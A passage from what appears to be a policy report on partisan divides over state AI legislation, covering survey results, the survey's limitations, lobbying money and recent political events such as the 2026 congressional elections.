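| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
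| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

Only 129 of 7,355 legislators, or about 2%, took part in the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. About 43 were Democrats and 84 were Republicans. Gaps of around 30 points are unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small numbers, but the survey provides little evidence about smaller gaps. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they cannot show how often party conflict killed a bill. Most of the case studies also concern bias or transparency, not misuse.

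The authors think there are fewer chances for cooperation than in 2022, as lobbying has become better organised and vague worries have turned into disputes over particular rules. The state legislators' group has no Republican members. Much more money is also involved. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation.

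These changes weaken any lesson from 2018 that depends on legislators having no fixed views about AI. Cooperation is still possible, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act showed in 2025. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and stressed the need to regulate AI. President Trump can still veto what they pass. In a Republican state, a bill that Democrats in other states wrote together may need a new sponsor and a different description of the problem, much as the Idaho bill did.
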